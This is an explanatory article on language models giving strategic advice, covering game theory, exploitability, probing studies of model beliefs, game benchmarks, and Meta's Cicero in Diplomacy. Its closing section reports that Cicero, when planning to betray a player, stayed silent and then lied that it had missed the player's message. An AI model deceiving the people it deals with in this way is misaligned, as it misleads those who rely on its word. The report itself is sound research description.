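# Language models as strategic advisors: how reliable their advice is, how it is grounded, and what is risked by delegating to them

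## Strategic advice from a language model: the basic ideas

Large language models, such as those behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, are programs trained on very large collections of text to produce text. People consult them about many decisions, including strategic ones, where the result depends on the choices of other people, firms or programs as well as their own. For example, a seller might ask what price to open with, or a poker player might ask whether to call a bet.

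The best strategic advice depends on what other people do, whereas a doctor who consults a model about a scan is looking for a fact that stays the same whatever anyone does next. A price of $90 may be excellent while the shop across the road charges $100, and poor once that shop drops to $80. The rival may be asking a language model too, possibly the same one, and then the advice one side gets changes what the best advice is for the other. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied AI help in a three-player trading game and listed the ways one player's move affects the others. A player gains only from trades that somebody else accepts. Each completed trade changes what is left for everyone to trade, including the player who took no part in it. Each offer also reveals something about how much the person making it values the goods.

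Strategic advice covers many settings. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveys work on bargaining, pricing, auctions and hidden-role party games such as Werewolf. Companies want advice on entering a market or answering a competitor. Players want it for card and board games, including the negotiation game Diplomacy, for which Meta built Cicero, a system that combines a language model with a planner. Researchers put models in the role of planner or commander in simulated military crises. Software can also take the advice. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026), a small language model gives computer-controlled fighters a general direction every five seconds, while a faster program handles their individual moves.

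### Games, strategies and equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on the choices of the others. Any such situation is called a game, so the word covers a price war as well as chess. *The Traveler's Dilemma*, a Scientific American article by the economist Kaushik Basu, describes a simple game he devised in 1994. An airline has damaged identical antiques belonging to two travelers, Lucy and Pete. The airline manager does not know what the antiques cost, so he asks each traveler to write down a price without conferring. If the two claims match, he pays each traveler that amount. If they differ, he takes the lower claim as the true price and pays $2 more than that to the traveler who wrote it and $2 less to the other.

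Basu allowed claims of any whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If the only allowed claims are 2, 3 and 4, the game fits in a small table. Each cell lists Lucy's payment first and Pete's second.

| | Pete claims 2 | Pete claims 3 | Pete claims 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucy claims 2 | 2, 2 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Lucy claims 3 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 5, 1 |
| Lucy claims 4 | 0, 4 | 1, 5 | 4, 4 |

The numbers are payoffs, and each measures how good an outcome is for one player. Here they count only dollars, but a payoff should also include whatever else the player cares about, such as a reputation or a friendship.

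A strategy is a rule that says what a player does in every situation that can arise in the game. Each traveler moves only once, so a strategy here is just a claim. In a longer game, a strategy must also cover later moves, so "open at $90, accept anything above $80, leave after the third refusal" is closer to a strategy than "ask for $90".

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. We find Lucy's best responses by reading down the columns. If Pete claims 4, her best response is 3, which gives her 5. If he claims 3 or 2, her best response is 2.

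An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. The table's only equilibrium is for both travelers to claim 2. If both claimed 4, Lucy could gain a dollar by claiming 3 instead, and if both claimed 3, she could gain a dollar by claiming 2. In the full game, the same reasoning leads from 100 down to 2, so the travelers leave with $2 each when they could have had $100 each. This illustrates the remark in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* that none of the players need have intended the outcome they produce.

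### Exploitability

In many games, such as rock-paper-scissors, any fixed choice is a mistake because an opponent who can predict it can beat it. Players can avoid this by using a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players use each action a third of the time.

Rock-paper-scissors is also a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player wins the other loses. In two-player games of this kind there is an exact measure of how badly a strategy can go wrong. Equilibrium play by both sides gives the first player a definite average payoff, which game theorists call the value of the game. Exploitability, as Cloud, Wang and Kerr (2022), in *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*, define it, is the gap between that value and what the strategy earns against its worst opponent:

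exploitability = value of the game − worst-case average payoff of the strategy

Suppose a model advises a player to choose rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0.

| Opponent always plays | Average payoff per round of the advised strategy |
|---|---|
| Rock | ½ × 0 + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × (−1) = 0 |
| Paper | ½ × (−1) + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 1 = −0.25 |
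| Scissors | ½ × 1 + ¼ × (−1) + ¼ × 0 = 0.25 |

An opponent who mixes actions gets a weighted average of these three results, so no opponent can do better than one who always plays paper. The value of the game is 0, so the exploitability is 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25 per round. Playing each action a third of the time has an exploitability of 0, and always playing rock has an exploitability of 1.

*Student of Games* (2021), which presents a program for playing several kinds of games, describes equilibrium play in two-player zero-sum games as "perfect defence" because on average it does not lose to any opponent. Such play can still win little against weak opponents. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) ran 1,000-round matches among 43 programs, most of them old competition entries and some of them deliberately weak. Purely random play,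 the equilibrium strategy in this game, earned an average of 0. The best program, Greenberg, earned about 288 points per match by predicting its opponents, and no program took more than about 4 points from it. Lanctot and colleagues conclude that neither average winnings nor exploitability is enough by itself to judge a player.

The guarantee weakens outside two-player zero-sum games. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, both keeping left is an equilibrium and so is both keeping right, but they can crash if each follows a different one. "Play the equilibrium" is therefore incomplete advice, because each driver also needs to know which equilibrium the other has in mind.

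### What "good advice" can mean

Advice can be good because it is safe against any opponent, because it does best against the likely opponent, or because it is best for the group. In the travelers' table, each standard leads to a different claim. The safe claim is 2, which guarantees Lucy at least $2, while 3 and 4 can both leave her with nothing. If Pete will probably claim 4, Lucy's best claim is 3. To earn the most money together, both should claim 4, for a total of $8, since no other pair of claims would earn them more than $6.

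How much the choice of standard matters depends on how people play, and in this game most do not play the equilibrium. In *Experts Playing the Traveler's Dilemma*, Becker, Carter and Naeve (2005) had members of the Game Theory Society, who almost certainly understood the logic, play the full game. By Scientific American's count, 45 of the 51 entrants named a single number. Three of them chose 2, ten chose 100, and 23 chose something from 95 to 99. The winner averaged $85. Against someone who claims 97, a claim of 2 pays $4 and a claim of 96 pays $98, so a model that recommended the textbook answer of 2 would have cost its user a lot of money.

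An adviser on this game needs to know the size of the bonus and penalty, because a high claim is not always the better advice. Monica Capra and colleagues ran a version with claims from 80 to 200 cents, in which the equilibrium is 80 whatever the size of the bonus and penalty. With a bonus of 5 cents, the average claim was 180. With a bonus of 80 cents, it was 120, and when people played repeatedly for large bonuses, their claims drifted down toward 80.

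One difficulty with advising the group is deciding who belongs to it. The outcome that is best for Lucy and Pete together is the worst one for the airline. Similarly, two competing shops do best together by charging a high price, which their customers pay. Another difficulty is that Pete may not go along. An advisor that works only for Lucy can point out that a joint claim of 4 is best for both, but if Pete does claim 4, she earns a dollar more by undercutting him.

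A player can compromise between safety and profit. Suppose an opponent follows the flawed advice above and plays rock half the time. Always playing paper is the best response and earns 0.25 per round, but it has an exploitability of 1, since the opponent may switch to scissors. A player who plays paper on a randomly chosen fifth of the rounds, and chooses among the three moves with equal probability on the rest, earns 0.05 per round and risks at most 0.2. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) applies a more refined version of this idea. Its program computes a reply assuming that the opponent follows the predicted pattern only with a certain probability, then calculates how much that reply could lose to a perfect opponent before using it.

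Targeting a particular opponent's weaknesses can do worse than equilibrium play, as an experiment in small-scale poker shows. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) trained a neural network (not a language model) to depart from equilibrium play when an opponent seemed to have a weakness. Against a wildly aggressive opponent, the network earned 0.82 big blinds (a standard unit of poker stakes) per hand more than equilibrium play did, but it earned 0.17 less against an opponent who only called a little too often.

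### From a description to an action

Strategic advice follows the same steps in every setting. Someone describes the situation, and the model forms beliefs about the other players, chooses a strategy and states how confident it is. A person or an agent then acts on the advice. A model asked for a one-word answer may write out none of these steps, but they still help locate mistakes, because bad advice can come from any of them.

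The description has to cover who the players are, what each can do and in what order, and what each knows and wants. Leaving something out can change the game. If Lucy and Pete share a bank account and Lucy forgets to mention it, the model will work from the table above, even though the payoff that matters to her is the sum of the two numbers in each cell. With that payoff, her best response to a claim of 4 is to claim 4 as well.

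In game theory, a belief is a set of probabilities for the things a player cannot see, such as an opponent's cards or plans. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) uses the word in this sense and notes that it need not match what philosophers of mind mean by it. Suppose the model gives a 50% chance that Pete will claim 4 and a 50% chance that he will claim 2. Claiming 3 then pays Lucy $2.50 on average and claiming 2 pays $3, so the model should recommend 2. Lucy then adds a detail about Pete that is four times as common among people who claim 4 as among people who claim 2. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, the chance that Pete will claim 4 rises to 80%. Claiming 3 then pays $4 on average and claiming 2 pays $3.60, so the model should recommend 3.

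A model can form a correct belief and still choose a bad action, so Sobotka and colleagues examine the link from observation to belief separately from the link from belief to action.

Stated confidence matters because the recommendation changes at a threshold, in this example a two-thirds chance that Pete claims 4. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency with which statements prove right. If a well-calibrated model gives 80% to each of a hundred statements, about eighty of them are true. If the model puts the chance of a 4 at 80% when 60% would be accurate, it recommends 3, although 2 would pay more ($3.20 against $3). Lucy cannot detect this error from the recommendation alone.

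### Advisor, coach and delegate

The last step can take several forms, described here in Zhu and colleagues' terms. An advisor proposes an action and gives a reason, and the user accepts, changes or ignores the proposal. A coach comments on a plan the user has already drafted, and the user again decides. A delegate chooses an action and carries it out for the user. In Zhu and colleagues' version, the user could read the delegate's reasons but could not veto or alter its decision. The principal is the person or organisation that a model advises or acts for.

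An advisor recommends that Lucy claim 3, but she can still write 2. With a coach, Lucy first says that she plans to write 4, and the coach points out that 3 would pay her a dollar more if Pete writes 4. A delegate sends the claim to the airline for her. The same model can fill any of these roles, which differ in who proposes a claim first and who makes the final decision.

Zhu and colleagues classify ordinary chat assistants as advisors, study features that ask the user to reason first as coaches, and products such as ChatGPT Agent as delegates. Some products let the user choose the role. The programming tool Claude Code, for example, can draw up a plan, ask before each edit, or edit files without asking. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) separates models that assist people from models that interact with each other. A delegate that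 bargains for its principal against somebody else's delegate does both.

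## How a language model picks a strategy on its own

Without outside tools, a language model that gives strategic advice must estimate what the other players will do and then find the action that scores highest against them. It can go wrong at either step, and a small game shows how the mistakes differ. An opponent goes left or right. Action A scores 6 points if the opponent goes left and 0 otherwise, while action B always scores 3. If p is the probability of left, A scores 6p on average, so A is better when p is above 50%.

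| Belief that the opponent goes left | A pays on average | B pays | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.2 | 3 | A |
| 40% | 2.4 | 3 | B |

Suppose the opponent goes left 70% of the time. One model reports a 40% chance of left and recommends B, which would be the right choice if that estimate were correct. Another model correctly estimates 70% but still recommends B, so it fails to act on its estimate. In both cases the user gets the same advice and loses 1.2 per round on average. More information about the opponent could correct the first model's estimate, but it would not help the second model, whose estimate is already right.

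### Reading beliefs from inside the model

To tell these mistakes apart, Sobotka and colleagues looked at the numbers inside three open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. All three are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. They played three games, each with something hidden that a good player must infer:

- In a repeated game with two actions, the model faces an opponent who chooses between them with fixed probabilities. The model sees the payoffs and all past moves, but not the probabilities.
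- In an enlarged version of Kuhn poker, three players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds. The highest card wins, and the other players' cards are hidden.
- In The Chameleon, four players each give a one-word clue to a secret word that one of them, the chameleon, does not know. The others try to identify the chameleon, who tries to work out the word.

Each layer of a language model turns the prompt into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Sobotka and colleagues recorded the hidden state from a middle layer at the end of the prompt, just before the model named its action. They trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates the hidden fact from those numbers. If h is the hidden state, the probe computes Wh + b and converts the result into probabilities. Training uses games whose answers the researchers know, and it adjusts W and b without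 changing the language model. The researchers tested each probe on games not used in training. They also asked the model the same question in words.

The probes beat the model's own answers on four of the five hidden facts tested. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, which required a cruder method than a trained probe. A model's answer may therefore put the chance of left at 40% while its hidden state supports an estimate much closer to 70%.

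To check whether the probe was doing the reasoning itself, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of formula directly on the payoffs and past moves. This formula did almost as well as the probe at estimating how often the opponent played each action, which mostly requires counting. But it did no better than chance at finding the game's equilibrium or telling which of two types the opponent belonged to, so the model must have done part of the reasoning for those tasks. The comparison with the model's verbal answers still favours the probe, because the probe learned from thousands of solved examples and the model answered without any.

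The link from observations to beliefs weakened as the inference required more steps. In the easiest version of the opponent-type task, the prompt stated how likely each type was to play each action. In the larger models, the probes identified the type more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type behaved differently in "red" and "blue" rounds. When the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, the model had to work out each type's equilibrium strategy, and accuracy was sometimes close to guessing.

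The models' changes in belief also followed Bayes' rule less closely as play went on. In one of the prompts, the first type plays A 28% of the time and the second type plays it 63% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each A should multiply the odds of the second type by 0.63/0.28 = 2.25, so a player who thinks the second type is 50% likely should raise that to 69% after one A. Sobotka and colleagues measured the correlation between the models' changes in belief and the changes the rule requires. It fell below half its starting value by round 10 of the two-action games and by the third turn of the other two games. Llama's changes also became too small. For example, if it multiplied the odds by 1.5 instead of 2.25, it would move from 50% to only 60%.

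In a long negotiation, a model with this weakness would react too little when the other side changed its behaviour. The opponent's first and latest moves were also easier to read from Llama's hidden state than the moves in between. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating early, cheating in the middle and cooperating again at the end, though they did not test this.

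### The right belief and the wrong action

For the two-action games, Sobotka and colleagues compared what each model earned with what it would have earned by playing the best response to the belief that the probe had read from it. The best response would have earned more in about 95% of games. This figure includes even tiny gains, which are possible whenever a model gives the worse action a slight probability, so the size of the loss is more informative. Llama's earnings covered only 34.4% of the gap between random and perfect play, and acting on its decoded beliefs would have recovered 96.2% of what it missed. In a game where random play earns 4 and perfect play earns 6, Llama would earn about 4.7, and acting on its beliefs would raise that to about 5.95.

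The names of the actions explain part of this belief-action gap. When the best response was called A, Llama often gave it a probability above 90%, but when it was called B, the probability was much lower. The bias toward A remained when the researchers listed B first. If the two actions in the opening example swapped names, A would be the safe 3 and B the gamble worth 4.2. A model that correctly estimated a 70% chance of left, but chose A 60% of the time because of its letter, would earn 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4.2 = 3.48 on average instead of 4.2.

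Two further experiments tested whether the decoded beliefs affect the models' choices. In one, the researchers pushed the hidden state toward a different belief about the opponent. In the two-action games, this moved the model's play in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In the other, they wrote the decoded belief into the prompt. This changed the models' choices much more and reduced the letter bias but did not consistently raise payoffs.

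A model's good action is also weak evidence that its belief is accurate. Llama chose the best response 94% of the time in the version of the opponent-type task where its belief about the type was least accurate. The prompt always included the payoffs, and Llama did worse when it also included the possible probabilities of each action. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that Llama may have responded directly to the past moves without working out the type. Telling a model more about an opponent therefore does not always improve its advice.

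Newer models did better, although researchers could test only what they wrote, because their makers do not give access to the hidden states. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before they answered, reported more accurate beliefs and mostly lost the letter bias, and their beliefs drifted more slowly. GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without written reasoning, was biased toward B. In two-action games, a best response to its stated belief would have beaten its actual play in only 8.5% of trials. With a third action, the figure rose to 28.1%.

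### Guessing how other people think

The opponents in these experiments mostly followed fixed probabilities, but people also reason about one another. Economists study this with a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, the average is 50 and the best guess is about 33. If everyone else reasons this far and guesses 33, the best guess is 22. Another step gives 15, and repeating the reasoning leads to 0, the equilibrium. A player's guess shows roughly how many steps of reasoning they expect from the others.

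In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) gave 16 versions of the guessing game to five models (Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of GPT-4o) and collected 50 answers per model for each version. The models guessed lower than the people in the original experiments. When the target was two-thirds of the average, people averaged 36.73, according to Dolan's *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (2026), while the models' averages ranged from 2.80 to 22.24. When the target was half the average, people averaged about 27, Claude 12.72 and Llama 2.00.

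A lower guess takes more steps of reasoning but can be worse advice. In a group that averages 36.73, the winning number is about 24.5. A guess of 22.24 is close, whereas 2.80 is almost 22 too low and would suit only a group that averaged about 4. The mistake is expecting too much reasoning from the other players, which is similar to advising a claim of 2 in the traveler's dilemma.

The models also all missed a simple argument for guessing 0 in the two-player version. If the guesses are a and b, the target is (a + b)/3, which lies below the midpoint between them, so the lower guess is always closer. Guessing 0 therefore wins or ties whatever the other player does. The models did choose low numbers in this version, but they did so by estimating the opponent's guess. Alekseenko and colleagues found that the models responded sensibly to other changes. Claude and GPT-4o raised their guesses when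 the target depended on the highest number instead of the average, and models told to play as someone who reflects little also guessed higher.

Language models can change their guesses a lot when told what kind of opponent they face. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) gave the two-thirds game to 28 models in October 2025 and told them whether they were playing against humans, other AI models or AI models like themselves. Among the 21 models that clearly adjusted their guesses, the typical guess was 20 against humans and 0 against AI. A guess of 20 is only a little below the target of about 24.5 for the group that averaged 36.73. Of the models that did not adjust, GPT-3.5 Turbo typically guessed 50 against everyone and GPT-4.1 nano guessed 0. Kim calls the adjustment "self-awareness", but it could simply reflect an assumption that AI players reason further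 than people do.

People seem to make the same assumption. In an experiment by Barak and Costa-Gomes, included in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), people chose significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people. That paper compares studies of models and people, and across those studies models tended to be fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. Exceptions include *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, in which the models reasoned at most about one step ahead in the guessing game, less than people usually do. The direction of the error depends on the model, so a user who knows who the other players are should say so in the prompt.

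### Choosing at random

In rock-paper-scissors and many other games, the right advice is a mixed strategy, which language models have trouble producing. A model writes by drawing each word from a set of probabilities, so in principle it could name rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. But training shapes those probabilities to produce likely text, so they may not match the ones a game requires. Llama's preference for the letter A is an example. Vidler and Walsh (2025) adjusted temperature, a setting that controls how varied the draws are, but found that models still struggled to choose evenly.

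An opponent can exploit a player who favors some moves over others or whose moves depend on what just happened. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) tested whether people and models playing rock-paper-scissors chose their next move based on the outcome of the last round. The dependence was statistically significant in 63 of 126 model runs (50%) and for 36 of 90 people (40%), so the models were at least as predictable as the people by this measure.

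An advisor can recommend the probabilities and leave the draw to a die or a computer program, but it first has to recognise that the situation calls for a random choice. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) presents an experiment designed to test this step separately.

The game comes from an old Chinese story about the horse races of Tian Ji. Each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In each round, both players secretly pick an unused horse. The faster horse wins its player a point, and a tie gives each player half a point. Picking at random from the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy, and no plan beats it on average, not even one that sacrifices a slow horse to the opponent's fastest.

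Before each move, the program randomly picked one of the model's remaining horses and told the model that it could use this suggestion, so a model could randomise just by accepting. Yang then compared two explanations of each model's moves: that it usually took the suggestion, or that it ignored the suggestion. In the first round, a model that ignores the suggestion still matches it one time in seven by chance, while under Yang's assumptions a model that is deliberately randomising matches it about 66% of the time. A first-round match therefore multiplies the odds that the model is deliberately randomising, rather than ignoring the suggestion, by about 4.6, and a mismatch multiplies them by 0.4.

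Five models played ten tournaments against each opponent under each of three prompts. One prompt included the story and encouraged the model to win cleverly, another gave only the rules, and the third stated that random choice was the equilibrium. The two weaker models, Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini, hardly randomised under any prompt, and Doubao kept racing its fastest horse early. The stronger models (GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning switched off) often took the random suggestion when the prompt stated the equilibrium and they faced another strong model. With the story prompt, o4-mini initially identified random play as the likely equilibrium but later rejected the idea.

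A model that accepts the suggestion after reading the answer in the prompt shows that it can follow a hint, which is easier than discovering the strategy itself. The stronger models also stopped randomising against weaker ones, but this was not necessarily a mistake, since a predictable opponent can be worth exploiting. The results cover only five models from early 2025, with ten tournaments per pair, so they do not show how well the best current models would do.

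### How ability varies across models and games

A model that does well in one game may do badly in another. In *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models on 13 games, with 30 plays of each. They estimated how many steps of reasoning best explained each model's choices. In their statistical model, a level-0 player chooses at random, and higher-level players respond to lower-level ones, making fewer mistakes as their level rises. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(γkU), where k is the level, U is the action's expected payoff and γ adjusts for the game.

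In the opening example, with γ = 1 and payoffs fixed at 4.2 and 3, a level-0 player picks the better action 50% of the time, a level-1 player 77% of the time and a level-3 player 97% of the time. The estimates below are average levels for a few of the games.

| Model | Competitive game | Cooperative game | Mixed-motive game |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 4.74 | 2.80 | 0.14 |
| o3-mini | 1.31 | 3.55 | 3.35 |
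| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 3.55 | 2.72 |
| GPT-4o | 1.54 | 0.60 | 1.67 |

Each of the three reasoning models in the table (all but GPT-4o) led in several games, counting ties, but none led in every game. The level describes the pattern of a model's choices, and the guessing game shows that deeper reasoning does not always earn more.

Asking a model to reason step by step had equally uneven effects. It raised Claude 3 Opus from 1.13 to 4.26 in the competitive game but lowered it from 3.39 to 0.27 in the cooperative one. Jia and colleagues also found that personal details in the prompt could change a model's estimated level. GPT-4o's rose, for instance, when they gave it a female persona. Someone who mentions such details when asking for advice might therefore get a different strategy for the same problem.

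Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. *GenStrat* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent ones on new two-player card games with betting, generated by a program so that a model cannot rely on remembering the solution to a famous game. In its tournament, 12 models played more than 40,000 matches across 50 generated games. Each match was a single deal, and the models kept no memory of earlier matches.

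| Model | Rating, in chips | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 | 0.52 to 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | 0.56 to 0.70 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | 0.34 to 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | 0.08 to 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 |

The difference between two models' ratings predicts how much more one will gain than the other in a single deal. Newer models generally did better, but the leaders are too close to rank with confidence. The choice of model mattered most in games where the best move depended on how the rest of the deal might unfold. The best and worst models were 1.8 chips apart in the third of games where this dependence was weakest, and 5.0 chips apart in the third where it was strongest.

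Shadarevian and colleagues also computed exact equilibria for 27 of the games and had ten models play against them. The five strongest broke even on average, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra chose an action that lost nothing against equilibrium play in 99.1% of its decisions. A player who breaks even against an equilibrium opponent can still be exploitable, just as someone who always plays rock breaks even against a random opponent but loses to one who expects rock. The strongest models rarely randomised, and GPT-6 Astra nearly always gave the same answer in the same situation. The researchers estimated that an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal by exploiting this habit in the top models. They assumed that the models' other moves followed the equilibrium, so the true loss could be higher.

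In another experiment in the study, also relevant to the belief-action gap, models played against computer programs with fixed strategies, which were either described in the prompt or kept hidden. For five solved games, the researchers scored each model from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best.

| Model | Strategy described | Strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
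| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores slightly above 1 are due to chance in the deals. When GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were given a description of what the opponent would do, they found nearly the best response, so in these games they had little trouble acting on correct information. Llama scored the same with and without the description, as expected of a model that cannot use the information it has. The stronger models may still have this problem in larger games, as GPT-5.4 mini did when there was a third action. Only two of the 27 solved games come from the hardest third, because the others in that third were too large to solve on one machine.

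In all four model families tested, the version that reasoned for longer won more chips, but the gain was statistically significant only for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In games that called for planning ahead or using private information, models also won more when they reasoned about those things, but reasoning about the opponent brought no similar benefit. A single deal gives a player little chance to learn about an opponent, so longer contests might give a different result.

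Training can target this weakness. *Strat-Reasoner* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write down its guesses about what the opponent intended with its last move, what reply the opponent expected, and what the opponent would do next. A judge compared these guesses with the opponent's own written reasoning and actual next move, and the model was rewarded for accurate guesses as well as for winning. This raised performance by an average of 22.1% across several games. The training opponents were also language models, because people do not normally write out their reasoning as they play. The method may therefore not correct a model's tendency to overestimate how much people reason.

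## Grounding advice in a planner, a solver or a simulator

Grounding means tying a recommendation to something outside the model's text, such as the rules, a solver, a simulator or data. Language models are often bad at finding a best response and at choosing at random, but ordinary software can do both easily once it has an exact description of a small game. A solver computes equilibrium or near-equilibrium strategies for a game written in formal terms. A simulator plays the game out to measure what each strategy earns. The table shows three ways to divide the work between such software and a language model.

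| Design | What goes in | What the software computes | What comes out | What the language model contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planner chooses and the model talks | The board and the conversation so far | The other players' likely moves and a good reply | A move, and messages that fit it | The wording of the messages |
| A solver computes and the model explains | A position in a game that the solver already knows | Near-equilibrium probabilities for each action | A rule in words, and advice based on it | Applying the rule to a new case |
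| The model writes the game down | A situation described in ordinary language | A solution or simulation of the written game | A move or a strategy | The rules, payoffs or candidate strategies |

### A planner chooses and the model talks

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players command the European powers before World War I and compete for supply centres, the territories that decide who wins. Before each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, and no promise is binding. Then they reveal their orders at the same time. One player's unit can support another's, so an attack often depends on a partner who may be lying.

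In 2022, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, introduced Meta's Cicero. Its language model was tiny by later standards, with 2.7 billion parameters, and had trained on messages from about 40,000 online games. A separate planner chose the moves. Cicero went through these steps during each negotiation:

1. An imitation model, trained on human games, read the board and the conversation and estimated how likely a person would be to make each move.
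2. The planner shifted those estimates toward moves that would benefit the player making them.
3. The planner picked a good move for Cicero against the predicted moves of the others.
4. The language model received the planned moves for Cicero and for the person it was talking to, and wrote candidate messages to match.
5. Filters threw out bad candidates, and Cicero sent one that survived.

Cicero replanned whenever it sent or received a message, and it played its latest plan when the turn ended.

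The second step balances human habit against self-interest. The predicted probability of a move a is proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ), where τ(a) is the imitation model's estimate of that probability and Q(a) is the move's expected payoff for the player making it. A larger λ keeps the prediction closer to human habit. Suppose the imitation model gives an ally an 80% chance of keeping a promise, which is worth 1 to the ally, and a 20% chance of betrayal, which is worth 2. The predicted chance of betrayal is 22% with λ = 10, 40% with λ = 1, and 97% with λ = 0.2. Because each player's payoff depends on what the others do, the planner repeats the calculation many times, using the average of its predictions so far.

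Cicero estimated how likely a player was to keep a promise, rather than labelling incoming messages as true or false. The promise itself raised the imitation model's estimate, and the payoff term lowered that estimate if the player stood to gain by breaking the promise.

The formula includes human habit because a program that learns only by playing against itself can settle on conventions that people do not share, like a driver who keeps left where everyone else keeps right. Bakhtin and colleagues had seen this happen with a self-taught program that was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several people.

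The planned moves that control a message are called its intent. Human messages are not labeled with intents, so the researchers trained another model to label them. That model learned from conversations in which the players seemed honest, so that each label matched what the message said rather than what a lying player later did. The language model then learned to write messages that fit a given intent. During play, Cicero's part of the intent was the move it actually planned to make, and this was the main source of its honesty. For the other player's part, the planner chose the move that was best for Cicero among those the player was likely to make.

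Experts rated messages from three versions of the language model in 126 situations, before any filtering.

| The language model received | Fits the board | Fits the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| The conversation and the board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| The conversation, the board and the intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Even the full version of Cicero contradicted the plan in about 7% of messages, so it needed filters. In small tests, a set of 16 classifiers caught 83% of nonsensical messages. A check for messages that made the planned moves less likely caught 65% of those messages and threw out 24% of all messages. Another filter predicted how the other players would respond to each message and rejected those that would hurt Cicero, such as a warning to the player it was about to attack. Experts preferred the messages this filter accepted to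 those it rejected only 62% of the time.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people who did not know they were facing a program. It scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero sometimes contradicted its own plans and did not consider how a message might affect a relationship over later turns.

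Later work suggests that Cicero won mainly through its moves. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports 180 games among copies of Cicero in which three of the seven could send messages. Copies that discussed moves finished with only 0.2 more supply centres than copies that sent random messages from old games (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. In another 24 games, two to four people played with Cicero in the remaining seats, and Cicero won 20.

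| | Cicero to people | People to people |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that the recipient thought were lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Messages with a broken promise | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |

People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, although it seems to have broken fewer promises. The players knew a program was taking part, which may have made them more suspicious. The figures for broken promises are rough, because they come from 53 and 35 messages flagged by software that was wrong about half the time. The measure of persuasion is sounder, because the players recorded their planned moves before the talks, and an attempt counted as successful if the recipient switched to a move the sender had suggested.

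Talk may matter more when people play each other. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) looked for eight tactics in human games, including discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. Players who used any of them tended to gain more supply centres that year. The correlations were modest, from 0.13 to 0.24, and do not show that the tactics caused the gains.

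Cicero was also dishonest at times. In Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), *AI Finds A Way*, the expert player Markus Zijlstra, who helped to develop Cicero, explains that when it planned to betray somebody, the language model wrote honest drafts and the filter rejected them all because they would give the plan away, so Cicero went silent. On the next turn it would often apologise and say that it had not seen the other player's message in time, presumably because people in the training games said this after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well, as long as Cicero did not repeat it to the same player. An intent covers only moves, so it does not stop Cicero from lying about whether it had read a message.

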